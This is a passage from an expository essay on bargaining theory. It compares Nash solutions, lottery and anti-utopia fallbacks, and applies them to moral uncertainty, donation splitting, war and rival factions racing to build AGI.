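The weighted solution counts the probabilities twice. The ecologists' 80% chance already gives them a fallback of 80, and the solution then uses the same 80% as a weight to give them more of what is left. The table compares the four ways of combining a fallback with a formula, all at odds of 20/80.

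| Case | Zero fallback, plain | Zero fallback, weighted | Lottery, plain | Lottery, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values, A's share | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Square-root values, A's share | 50% | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Tomasik's frontier, utilities | 57.7 / 66.7 | 33.3 / 88.9 | 33.3 / 88.9 | 26.2 / 93.1 |
| Nearby and distant resources, utilities | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

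The two middle columns each count the probabilities once. Their exact match on Tomasik's frontier is a coincidence. With 50/50 probabilities on the same frontier, the welfarists would get 57.7 with a zero fallback and 60.8 with the lottery fallback.

In the earlier example of a contest that destroys a tenth of the resource, using both the lottery and the weights left the division at 20/80. This follows from a condition central to *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991), which is that the solution should stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. The Nash solution meets this condition with or without weights. The costly lottery point, 18/72, lies on the straight line from 0/0 to 20/80, so moving the disagreement point there changes nothing. On Tomasik's frontier, the line from zero to the weighted solution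 passes through (20, 53), but the lottery gives the ecologists 80. They start well above the line, so the weights push the result further in their favour.

Using both weights and a lottery still has some merit. Without weights, a party gains by being counted twice, as happened when Abdullah split the all-species theory into two copies. Weights could also represent something other than the odds, such as patience or negotiating skill. But if they only repeat the odds, a party with a small chance of winning is penalized for it twice, and one of the middle columns is easier to defend.

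### What the Nash solution guarantees from zero

With the plain Nash solution and a fallback of zero, each of n parties always gets at least 1/n of the best it could get. This addresses the worry that a party might end up with less than it could expect from a lottery. Economists call this property midpoint domination, and Joel Sobel used it in 1981 and Hervé Moulin in 1983. For two people, *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) explains the midpoint as the result of flipping a coin to decide who becomes dictator.

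The weighted Nash solution has a similar property, in which each party gets at least pᵢ times its best. To prove it, suppose that no outcome gives anyone a utility below zero. Write mᵢ for party i's utility from its favourite outcome fᵢ, and uⱼ* for party j's utility at the weighted solution. Now replace the solution with a gamble that has a tiny chance of giving party i its favourite. Each party's utility changes by a small percentage, and the weighted sum of those percentages can't be positive, because the solution already maximizes the weighted sum of the logarithms. Written out, this condition is

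p₁u₁(fᵢ)/u₁* + p₂u₂(fᵢ)/u₂* + … + pₙuₙ(fᵢ)/uₙ* ≤ 1.

No term on the left is negative, so party i's term, pᵢmᵢ/uᵢ*, is at most 1. Therefore uᵢ* is at least pᵢmᵢ, which is party i's expected payoff from a lottery in which the losers get nothing.

This weakens the case for the lottery as a separate fallback. If losers would get nothing, the weighted solution from zero already gives every party at least as much as the lottery.

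The guarantee fails if the losers get something, because pᵢmᵢ leaves out whatever party i receives when someone else wins. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, Ann and Bob have to divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, but Bob is allergic to peanuts. From a fallback of zero, the Nash solution gives Ann the peanut butter cake and Bob the chocolate cake, so Ann gets half of her best outcome. If the winner of a coin toss would take both cakes, the toss is also worth half to her, and she loses nothing by agreeing. But if Bob would leave her the peanut butter cake when he wins, the toss is worth three quarters to her, and she does worse under the Nash solution.

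Using the coin toss as the fallback changes the division:

| Fallback | Nash solution | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Ann gets none of the chocolate cake | 1/2 | 1 |
| Toss, winner takes both cakes | Ann gets a quarter of it | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Toss, Bob leaves the peanut butter cake | Ann gets half of it | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Ann gets the whole peanut butter cake in every row. Gul and Pesendorfer think both extremes are defensible. Ann can argue that the peanut butter cake is irrelevant to Bob, so they should share the chocolate cake equally. Bob can argue that if he weren't allergic they would get one cake each, and that Ann doesn't mind which one she gets. For two people, Gul and Pesendorfer count a division as equitable if it is efficient and is worth at least as much to each person as a coin toss in which the winner takes both cakes.

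With three people, the minimum can be far below what a draw is worth. In another of their examples, the people choose between one outcome worth (1, 1, 1/2) and another worth (1/3, 1/3, 1). The second outcome gives everyone at least a third of their best. In an equal draw, the first two people would choose the first outcome and the third would choose the second, so the draw is worth 0.78 to each of the first two and 0.67 to the third. The Nash solution from zero is the first outcome, which gives the third person only 0.5.

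Some bargaining rules don't offer even the weaker guarantee. *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution* (Karos and Rachmilevitch, 2019) points out that the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone equal gains, can leave a person below the midpoint. For example, if Ann's utilities went up to 10 and Bob's only to 1, equal gains would give Ann at most 1, although half of her best is 5. The paper suggests getting as close to equal gains as the midpoint allows. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (Karos and Rachmilevitch, 2025) describes a rule that gives each person the midpoint and then divides the rest equally. If Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1, this gives them 2/3 each. Unlike the Nash solution, this rule only makes sense if their utilities are on a common scale.

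Midpoint domination singles out the Nash solution when combined with the 1991 condition about moving the disagreement point, but not on its own. Suppose a rule meets both conditions and picks some agreement for two parties. It must still pick that agreement after the disagreement point has moved almost all the way to it. The parties then have only a short stretch of frontier left to bargain over, which is nearly straight if the frontier is smooth. Midpoint domination forces the rule to pick the middle of that stretch. There, a small concession lowers one party's gain and raises the other's by the same percentage, as at the Nash solution.

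### Repeating the lottery

When a lottery point is below the frontier, the parties could treat it as a partial agreement and hold another lottery over what remains. Howard Raiffa proposed this in the early 1950s. In each round, the parties work out the best outcome each could get while the others keep their current fallbacks. The expected result of a fair draw among these outcomes becomes the next fallback, and the parties repeat this until they reach the frontier.

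Zehavi and Leshem (2014), in *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities*, work through a case with three assets, worth 20, 20 and 30 to the first player and 100, 50 and 10 to the second. Both players start from zero.

| Round | First player's best | Second player's best | New fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 160 | (35, 80) |
| 2 | 54 | 137.5 | (44.5, 108.75) |
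| 3 | 46.5 | 113.75 | (45.5, 111.25) |

In round 2, the second player can keep a utility of 80 with four fifths of the first asset, which leaves the first player with 4 + 20 + 30 = 54. After round 3 the players are on the frontier, where the first player has the third asset and 77.5% of the second, and the second player has the rest. The Nash solution is (45, 112.5) from zero and (46.5, 108.75) from the first lottery point, so Raiffa's procedure ends between them. If the parties want a single resource and have linear values, the first lottery is already on the frontier, so the procedure stops there with proportional shares.

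If the odds are unequal, the parties must also choose the odds for later rounds. On Tomasik's frontier, drawing at 20/80 in every round leads to about (25.3, 93.6), which is even worse for the welfarists than the weighted Nash solution from the lottery point. If the first draw uses 20/80 and later ones use a fair coin, the result is about (33.5, 88.8), close to the plain Nash solution. The second way seems better because the contest's odds determine what happens without any agreement, and the first round already accounts for them.

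Raiffa's procedure also resembles bargaining against a deadline. Suppose a fair draw decides who makes the offer in each round. In the last round, whoever makes the offer can demand everything, so before that draw each side expects its payoff at the lottery point. One round earlier, the proposer can offer the other side just that much and keep the rest. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems* (Imai and Salonen, 2012) analyses a game of this kind with very short rounds. The outcome is near Raiffa's solution when the deadline is close, and approaches a version of the Nash solution that depends on each side's patience when the deadline is far away.

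## Moral theories as the bargainers

In a 2009 blog post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone torn between moral theories should act on the decisions of an imaginary parliament. Each theory is given delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. If the majority always won, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the credence could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore had the delegates act as if chance would decide, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

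Newberry and Ord developed the idea, and they call the rule the delegates believe is in use "proportional chances voting". If the delegates make no deals, they all vote for their favourites, and the vote is the same as drawing a dictator at random. After bargaining, a ballot may instead name a compromise, which is why Newberry and Ord don't call their rule random dictatorship.

Moral theories face no real contest, so the person using the parliament has to stipulate the lottery, which gives every delegate something to bargain with. The delegates of a theory with 10% credence can offer to give up their 10% chance of getting their way, and the other delegates have a reason to make concessions in return. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually realize the lottery was a deception, but someone imagining a parliament can stipulate that its members never do.

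In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts vertebrates, which favours the linguine, and 10% to one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The last 20% goes to a rule against eating pork, which allows either of the other dishes. If nobody made a deal and the 20 delegates for that rule split evenly, the pie and the linguine would get 40 votes each and the curry 20.

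Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry. Sixty of them want to reduce the chance of pork, ten of those also object strongly to clams, and nobody objects strongly to curry. This is a guess, since Kira's theories have no utilities attached and the model has no formula for choosing between compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the parliament is too underspecified to predict in most cases. To make it precise, they leave out the voting and apply the weighted Nash solution.

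The final vote can also make choices between pairs of options circular. Suppose Kira gave equal credence to three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates would choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. Newberry and Ord count this circularity as a major defect.

### A coin weighted by credence

In the simplest case of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, two theories disagree about two options, a and b. The scales are arbitrary, so let the first theory value a at 1 and b at 0, and the second value a at 0 and b at 1. Choosing a with probability q, and b otherwise, is worth q on the first theory and 1 − q on the second. The anti-utopia point is (0, 0), so this is the same problem as dividing one resource from a fallback of zero. If a person's credences in the theories are p₁ and p₂, the weighted Nash solution sets q equal to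 p₁. With credences of 75% and 25%, she should choose a with a probability of 75%, the same probability as if she drew one theory at random, weighted by her credences, and let it dictate the choice.

So the random dictator outcome is the solution here, even though the fallback was the worst case for both theories. The solution is the same if the lottery itself is the fallback.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also cover every other fallback. If the fallback is worth d₁ on the first theory and d₂ on the second, the weighted solution sets

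q = p₁(1 − d₂) + p₂d₁,

and if this is above 1 or below 0, she should choose a or b for certain. For example, suppose she is evenly split and the fallback is doing nothing, which is worth −1 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Then q is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and she should choose b. Doing nothing would be worse than either option on the first theory, so its representative is in a weak position.

### Splitting a donation

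Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the result to James, a donor dividing a fixed budget between poverty relief and animal welfare. He is unsure how much animal suffering matters. On one theory poverty relief does far more good per dollar, and on the other animal welfare does. If both theories are linear in dollars, James faces the two-option problem, where the pure options are giving the whole budget to one cause or to the other. If his credences are 60% in the first theory and 40% in the second, he can follow the solution by giving 60% of the money to poverty relief and 40% to animal welfare. The anti-utopia and lottery points both lead to this division, as the proof for linear values implies.

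Other approaches to moral uncertainty rarely recommend splitting resources. The most popular one is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for it. A person averages each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by her credence in each, which requires a common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues work through a case with credences of 60% and 40%, in which each theory rates a dollar for its own charity five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If d% of the money goes to the charity favored by the theory with 60% credence, the average is 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so the other charity gets nothing.

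Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining approach does not favour splitting donations, though it seems to explain why many people want to. James could instead toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to poverty relief with a 60% chance and to animal welfare with a 40% chance. With linear values, the coin is worth exactly as much as the split on both theories. The Nash formula uses only those values, so it treats the two as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. They suspect either that these people's values aren't really linear or that splitting isn't better after all.

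Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one reply. If many people in James's position each tossed a weighted coin, the total would be divided nearly as if everyone had split. With 10,000 donors giving $1,000 each, poverty relief would almost always get between 58% and 62% of the money. They respond that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They would rather first settle what one uncertain person should do, and consider the effects of many people doing it later.

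Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is not sure he shares the intuition against the coin. The tie also disappears if either theory is even slightly risk-averse about money, because the split is then better than the coin on that theory and no worse on the other, so James should split. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the formula would still be indifferent in the exactly linear case. It would also count a gamble as a good compromise even if every theory agreed that the result would be either wonderful or terrible, as long as the average was high enough.

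### One decision or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's more serious objection concerns what counts as a single decision. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and separately between giving $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to support homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. The utilitarian value comes first in the table.

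| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two decisions, each has two options and the two theories disagree about which is better, so she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on both theories. A quarter of the time she would kill one person and support homeless people, which is 18 points worse on both theories than letting two die and giving to reduce extinction risk.

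If Jenny treats the two issues as one decision with four options, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point of the frontier, (−10, −10), is the (9, 9) option, in which each theory gives way on the issue it considers minor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the difference between this answer and the one from treating the issues separately the problem of small worlds. Only a model of every choice in Jenny's life would be fundamental, but nobody can work with one, and any smaller model seems arbitrary. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as every theory treats the two issues as independent.

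The lottery fallback gives the same pattern. In the joint decision, each theory's favourite has a 50% chance, so the fallback is halfway between (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which is (0, 0). The solution is again (9, 9), a gain of 9 for each theory. The two separate coins were also worth (0, 0), so Jenny ends up at the disagreement point if she separates the decisions. The same is true of any set of independent two-option choices. Combining them leaves each theory's fallback unchanged and only adds opportunities to trade.

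The disagreement point affects how lopsided Jenny's credences can be before the compromise, (9, 9), stops being the solution. With the weighted formula and the anti-utopia point, (9, 9) is the solution if her credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. With the weighted formula and the lottery point, the range shrinks to about 20% to 80%. With the plain formula and the lottery point, it is about 10% to 90%. Outside these ranges, the more credible theory's favourite option gets some of the probability.

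Kaczmarek and colleagues think decisionism gives a principled way to say how large a decision is. On this view, a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as options in one decision and choose (9, 9). She can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't consider one. This gives a good result in Jenny's case, but it makes the right choice depend on her capacity to plan, so someone with the same credences who could only think about one issue at a time would still be left tossing coins.

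Newberry and Ord describe the same trade-off for the parliament. If the delegates meet separately for every narrow decision, the person may make a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than another they could have made. If the delegates meet once to decide everything, no one can work out what they would choose. Newberry and Ord settle for using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options.

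Lloyd gets the benefits of a larger decision by letting the theories' representatives sign contracts about future choices. In his example, a person evenly split between two theories has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and another 100 to spend later on E or F. Each unit spent on D, E or F is worth 10, 2 or 1 respectively on the first theory, and 1, 2 or 10 on the second. If each representative spends half of the budget each time, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the second representative gives up her say now in exchange for the first one's say later, the person buys 100 units of D and then 100 of F, which is worth 1,100 on both. The person needs to expect the later choice, but she doesn't need to face both choices at once.

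### Theories with little credence

A method is fanatical if it lets a theory in which someone has almost no credence determine her choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is nearly certain that she should save a child from malaria, but who has also seen evidence that another charity converts people to a religion that, if true, would save them from eternal damnation. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, even a tiny credence in that religion can outweigh the child's life, since saving a soul is astronomically more valuable on the religious view. Bargaining removes this route to fanaticism because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of a theory's values.

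However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a bad enough fallback can have a similar effect. With the two options scaled as before and 1% credence in the second theory, the weighted solution is the second theory's preferred option whenever p₁(1 − d₂) + p₂d₁ ≤ 0. This requires d₁ to be far below zero, so that on the first theory the fallback is much worse than either option.

Suppose a health official is 99% sure of a theory that counts lives saved and 1% sure of a religious theory that forbids vaccine a. Vaccine a would save 1,000 lives and vaccine b 995. The religious theory allows b and considers a as bad as doing nothing. If the fallback is doing nothing, the weighted Nash solution is b for certain, because the secular theory's representative would lose so much if the talks failed that a few lives hardly change her gain from an agreement. The same holds as long as b saves at least 990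 lives. If b saved 900, the official would choose it with 10% probability.

When there are only two options, the lottery point makes the lottery itself the solution, so a theory with 1% credence has a 1% chance of getting its preferred option, however high the stakes are on that theory. In the vaccine case, the official would choose vaccine a with 99% probability, and the expected loss on the secular theory would be 0.05 lives. The anti-utopia point gives the same result with the weighted formula, but with the plain formula it gives each vaccine a 50% chance, because neither the point nor the formula uses the credences.

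With three options, the lottery doesn't guarantee so much. Suppose someone has 99% credence in theory X and 1% in theory Y, and can choose between these options:

| Option | Theory X | Theory Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | −10,000 | 10 |
| c | 0 | 9 |

Option b is Y's favourite, and a 1% chance of it lowers the expected value on theory X by 100 points, so the lottery point is (−90.1, 0.1). X's representative would gladly accept c to avoid the draw, and the plain Nash solution is c for certain. The weighted solution gives an 89% chance of a and an 11% chance of c. The anti-utopia point does worse here, since even the weighted solution from it is c.

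Rival factions would be sensible to give up 10 points to avoid a 1% risk of losing 10,000. But the uncertain person would never have carried out b, so under the plain formula she gives up her strongly favoured option to avoid a risk that exists only in the model. The lottery limits a theory's influence to its credence only if no low-credence theory's favourite option is disastrous according to the others.

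Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't assume that fanaticism is a mistake. In the vaccine case, someone might hesitate to call it one because choosing b would be only slightly worse on the theory the official believes. Newberry and Ord also think that resisting fanaticism has a drawback. They draw on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to empirical uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, is too timid about them, or leads to circular choices. They suspect that avoiding fanaticism comes close to requiring circular choices like the parliament's.

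Greaves and Cotton-Barratt changed their verdict between versions of their paper. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which puts theories on a common scale by equalizing the spread of their values across the options. Their working-paper abstract has the same conclusion. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is superior. They still raise the small-worlds objection and the worry about randomizing, so they have mostly changed how they weigh these points. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they also now ask for a disagreement point that is "reasonably simple and elegant" and leads to satisfactory decisions.

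### Owning a share of the budget

Some philosophers reach proportional giving more directly. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines that each moral theory has a representative, who receives a share of a person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. The representatives then bargain over how to use their shares. Lloyd's property rights approach and the "Moral Marketplace Theory" of Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd and Plant, also start from such shares. In each case, the disagreement point is what happens if all the representatives spend their own shares as they think best.

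If a donor is torn between deworming and soup kitchens, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so each spends her own share and the donations are proportional. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this matches what many people already do, citing Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has divided its money between several "worldviews".

Bargaining improves on proportional giving when the theories' favourite projects undo each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a malaria charity. If she puts fractions f, c and m of her savings into them, the results are worth

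Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

If she gives half to fertility and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and both values are 0. The Nash solution is to give everything to the malaria charity, which makes both values 3.

With unequal credences, the bargain splits the money between charities. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism were 80%, proportional giving would be worth 6 on that theory and −6 on the other. The plain Nash solution would give about 56% to the fertility charity, 44% to the malaria charity and nothing to contraception. This would be worth 6.9 and −4.3, which is better than proportional giving on both theories.

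In Jane's case, the dictator lottery has the same value as the proportional division because the theories are linear. Lloyd shows that the two fallbacks differ when a theory is risk-averse. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory whose utility is the square root of global health's share of the budget, and 40% in a theory whose utility is linear in the share spent on future generations. With the lottery as the disagreement point, health's representative would accept as little as 36% of the budget to avoid the draw, and the weighted Nash solution gives health about half. With the anti-utopia point, it gives health 43%. If the representatives own 60% and 40% of the budget from the start, health gets 60%.

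Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less of the budget because it is risk-averse. This objection is stronger for moral theories than for factions. A faction that fears a contest benefits from avoiding it, so it may reasonably accept a smaller share to do so. A risk-averse moral theory, however, gives up part of the budget to avoid a lottery that the donor would never hold.

The property rights approach has a weakness of its own, because it assumes proportionality rather than deriving it. It offers no separate argument to someone who doubts that a 60% credence should control 60% of the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead use credences as bargaining weights, and the shares depend on the theories' values. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their approach "builds in" proportionality as the default. They defend this by analogy with a market, where each trader starts with a fair endowment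 and may refuse any deal that makes her worse off. They think this gives them a principled disagreement point, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose theirs to get good results.

When a decision has no divisible budget, the representatives can't own shares of it, so Lloyd, like Kaczmarek and colleagues, goes back to the lottery. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in mineshaft A and 20 canaries in mineshaft B, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves its animals and drowns the others. Doing nothing saves slightly more than half of each group. The decision maker is torn between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which gives all animals equal status, and Shelly Kagan's view, under which a canary's life is assumed to be worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

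| Option | Singer | Kagan |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |

The lottery gives each representative a 50% chance of deciding. Kagan's representative would block shaft A and Singer's would block shaft B, so the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so the representatives can agree to do that whoever wins. A person following either theory alone would never leave both shafts open.

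A compromise isn't always possible. Suppose someone could save two people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. She has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that she pushes him. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then does whatever would have had the highest probability, so she wouldn't push him. This is close to the rule in Bostrom's parliament, where the delegates believe that chance plays a role but it doesn't.

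The second version protects minority theories only if compromises are available. If someone is 55% sure of one theory and faces ten separate trolley-like choices, she follows that theory all ten times. The lottery would have let the other theory decide four or five of them on average. She could avoid this by treating the ten choices as one decision, if she knew about them in advance and the stakes differed enough for the representatives to trade.

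Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider a representative who doesn't care how she uses her share. In their example, George has been saving for his dream car when a charity asks him for the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes in common-sense morality, which allows him to donate or to buy the car, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he ought to donate. The common-sense theory has no single top option, so a random dictator lottery runs into a tie. On the marketplace approach, George may donate everything, or he may donate only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view, which is small if that credence is small, and spend the rest on the car.

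The approaches that use a lottery or a proportional share as the fallback compare as follows:

| Approach | Fallback for a budget | Fallback for a single choice | How they choose a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry and Ord | Vote decided by chance | Vote decided by chance | Negotiation, then most votes |
| Lloyd | Proportional shares | Lottery weighted by credence | Position Maximin |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues | Proportional shares | Lottery weighted by credence | Plain Nash solution |

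Position Maximin is Lloyd's alternative to the Nash solution, and it also works for theories that don't assign expected values. Lloyd considers the efficient deals that every representative likes at least as much as the fallback. For each deal, he finds the fraction of the other deals that each representative likes no better than that one, and he picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. If the deals lie along a line and the two representatives want to move in opposite directions, he picks the midpoint.

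### Deals that depend on the size of the universe

If representatives can trade across decisions, they can also trade across possible worlds. In a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai posed a puzzle about such trades for Bostrom's parliament. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and therefore unlimited happy lives, but cosmologists now expect the amount to be finite and far smaller. Before this change in expectations, the delegates for total utilitarianism would have traded influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one, where they had much more at stake. Since the universe now seems small, that trade would leave the parliament under the control of delegates who care little about how much good its resources could do.

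Suppose that someone has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in egoism, and thinks that a vast universe and a small one are equally likely. Under utilitarianism, each unit of her budget is worth 1,000 times as much if the universe is vast, while under egoism its value doesn't depend on the universe's size. Without a deal, each theory's representative controls half the budget in both cases. The Nash bargaining solution with that fallback gives the utilitarian representative about 75% of the budget if the universe is vast and nothing if it is small, so the person should spend the whole budget on herself if she learns that the universe is small.

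Dai still cared about the good that the universe's resources could do, and he had never convened a parliament while the question was open. He asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the deal anyway. If not, he asked whether they should make such deals from then on, since cosmologists could still be wrong.

Lloyd discusses a similar case that doesn't involve the universe. A person has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. She is evenly split between two theories, and the later budget involves a purchase that would be terrible according to the first theory. The first theory's representative therefore gives up her say over the current budget. In return, the second theory's representative agrees that about 75 of the later units, if they arrive, will go to what the first theory recommends. If both representatives had been certain that the later units would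 arrive, they would have agreed on about 55.

If the second budget does arrive, Lloyd thinks the person should spend 55 units as the first theory recommends, not the 75 in the contract. He argues that the "dead hand" of her past evidence should not govern her now. When her moral beliefs change, he likewise works out the bargain again from the beginning with her current credences, so a theory she has largely given up no longer gets much influence from its earlier deals. In Dai's puzzle, this means that someone who learns that the universe is small should divide her budget equally between utilitarianism and egoism, as if she had always known.

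Lloyd's rule avoids the unwelcome result but gives up the gains from the trade. Before the person knew the size of the universe, the deal was better on both theories. The utilitarian got three quarters of the budget instead of half in the case that mattered, and the egoist got an average of about 62% instead of 50%. If the person recalculates after every discovery, neither representative can rely on such a deal, so neither has a reason to give anything up for it. Someone who wants those gains would have to honour the deal after learning that the universe is small, even though one theory then gets nothing.

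## Rival factions and the chance of winning

Rival factions, unlike moral theories, might really fight if talks failed, so their lottery has odds and costs that someone can try to estimate.

### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the result, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand.

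In Fearon's model, two states dispute a territory. If they fight, state A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, on a scale where the whole territory is worth 1. If both states value territory linearly, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A therefore prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any agreement that leaves A with less than p + b. Fearon calls the shares between these limits the bargaining range.

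Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each state. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and both do better with any agreement that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7. If war did no damage, the range would shrink to the single share of 0.6, as in the proof for proportional shares. The damage is measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have a wide range even if a war would destroy little.

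A share equal to A's chance of winning, p, is always within the range, but so are many others. The plain Nash solution gives A a share of p + (b − a)/2, which is 0.6 when the costs are equal. If war would cost A 0.05 and B 0.15, A gets 0.65, because B has more to lose from a breakdown. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, point out that a country may therefore want a leader who is more hawkish than its citizens. If war would cost each side 0.1 but A's leader ignores A's cost, A again gets 0.65, though the risk of war is greater.

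Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, although the range of deals that both sides prefer to war may vanish if both overestimate their chances. He also assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that states can divide whatever they are fighting over. He doubts that many disputes are indivisible. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war was which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, although this would have broken too many conventions to work in practice. States can also pay each other or link one dispute to another. But according to Tomasik, people seem to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money for it, and more willing when the other side also gives up something sacred.

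Rivals can also allocate something indivisible by drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts to avoid wars among themselves. Jackson and Morelli mention a general version, suggested by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two states hold a lottery with the same odds as the war but none of its costs. The lottery would be the agreement, with war as the fallback, and it works only if the loser honours the result.

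A bargaining range can also disappear when the odds depend on who attacks first. Suppose two evenly matched states would each have a 70% chance of winning if they struck first, and fighting would cost each 0.1. Each can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. Jackson and Morelli explain that each state must then expect the other to attack, which gives it a further reason to attack first.

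### Factions in a race

In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The winner could impose its values on every part of the universe its civilization can reach. If the two groups are equally matched, the race is worth 50 to each on the earlier scale, where winning is worth 100 and losing 0.

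The welfarists could instead propose a deal that removes 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with insects that larger animals don't depend on, and preserves some of every species. Lifelike robots or simulations without the suffering could replace some of the rest. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might rate this at about 60% of a full victory, so each side would get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50. The 60 is a guess, but some gain is likely because the two sides care most about different things.

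With any number of factions, a deal must offer faction i at least 100pᵢ points, where pᵢ is its chance of winning. If a faction would also lose 5 points by racing whoever won, as in Fearon's model, a 20% chance would entitle it to only 15.

The factions' chances of winning need not match their present strength. Tomasik thinks they depend on each side's money, political influence, technology and potential for growth. He expects concern about wild animals to grow a lot, so he would not settle early for a share that reflected the movement's current size. He compares this to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

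As before, risk-neutral factions can bargain as if they already owned separate futures of sizes p and 1 − p. In Tomasik's example, one faction wants to fill the universe with flourishing minds and needs stars for energy, while another wants paperclips and needs planets rich in iron and carbon. Each can trade away the part of its imaginary future that it needs less. Factions can also trade resources for restraint. For example, someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could offer stars from her imaginary future to factions that agree to run slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer.

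Tomasik's example of a paperclip faction with a 2/3 chance of winning and a staple faction with a 1/3 chance shows how much can depend on what the winner would do with things it doesn't care about. Suppose that staples can hold paperclips inside them without using extra resources, so that each unit of resources used for staples could also produce half as many paperclips as a unit used only for paperclips. Tomasik assumes that the staple faction wouldn't bother to add them if it won, so the lottery is worth 2/3 to the paperclip faction and 1/3 to the staple faction. The Nash solution uses half the resources for staples with paperclips inside and half for paperclips alone, which gives the staple faction 1/2 and the paperclip faction 3/4.

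But the staple faction could add the paperclips without losing anything. If it broke the tie in its rival's favour, as Soileau's rule requires, the lottery would be worth 5/6 to the paperclip faction and only 1/3 to the staple faction, and would already be on the Pareto frontier. In the first case, the staple faction gets an extra 1/6 in exchange for adding the paperclips, which a friendlier winner would have done anyway.

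### When nobody may win

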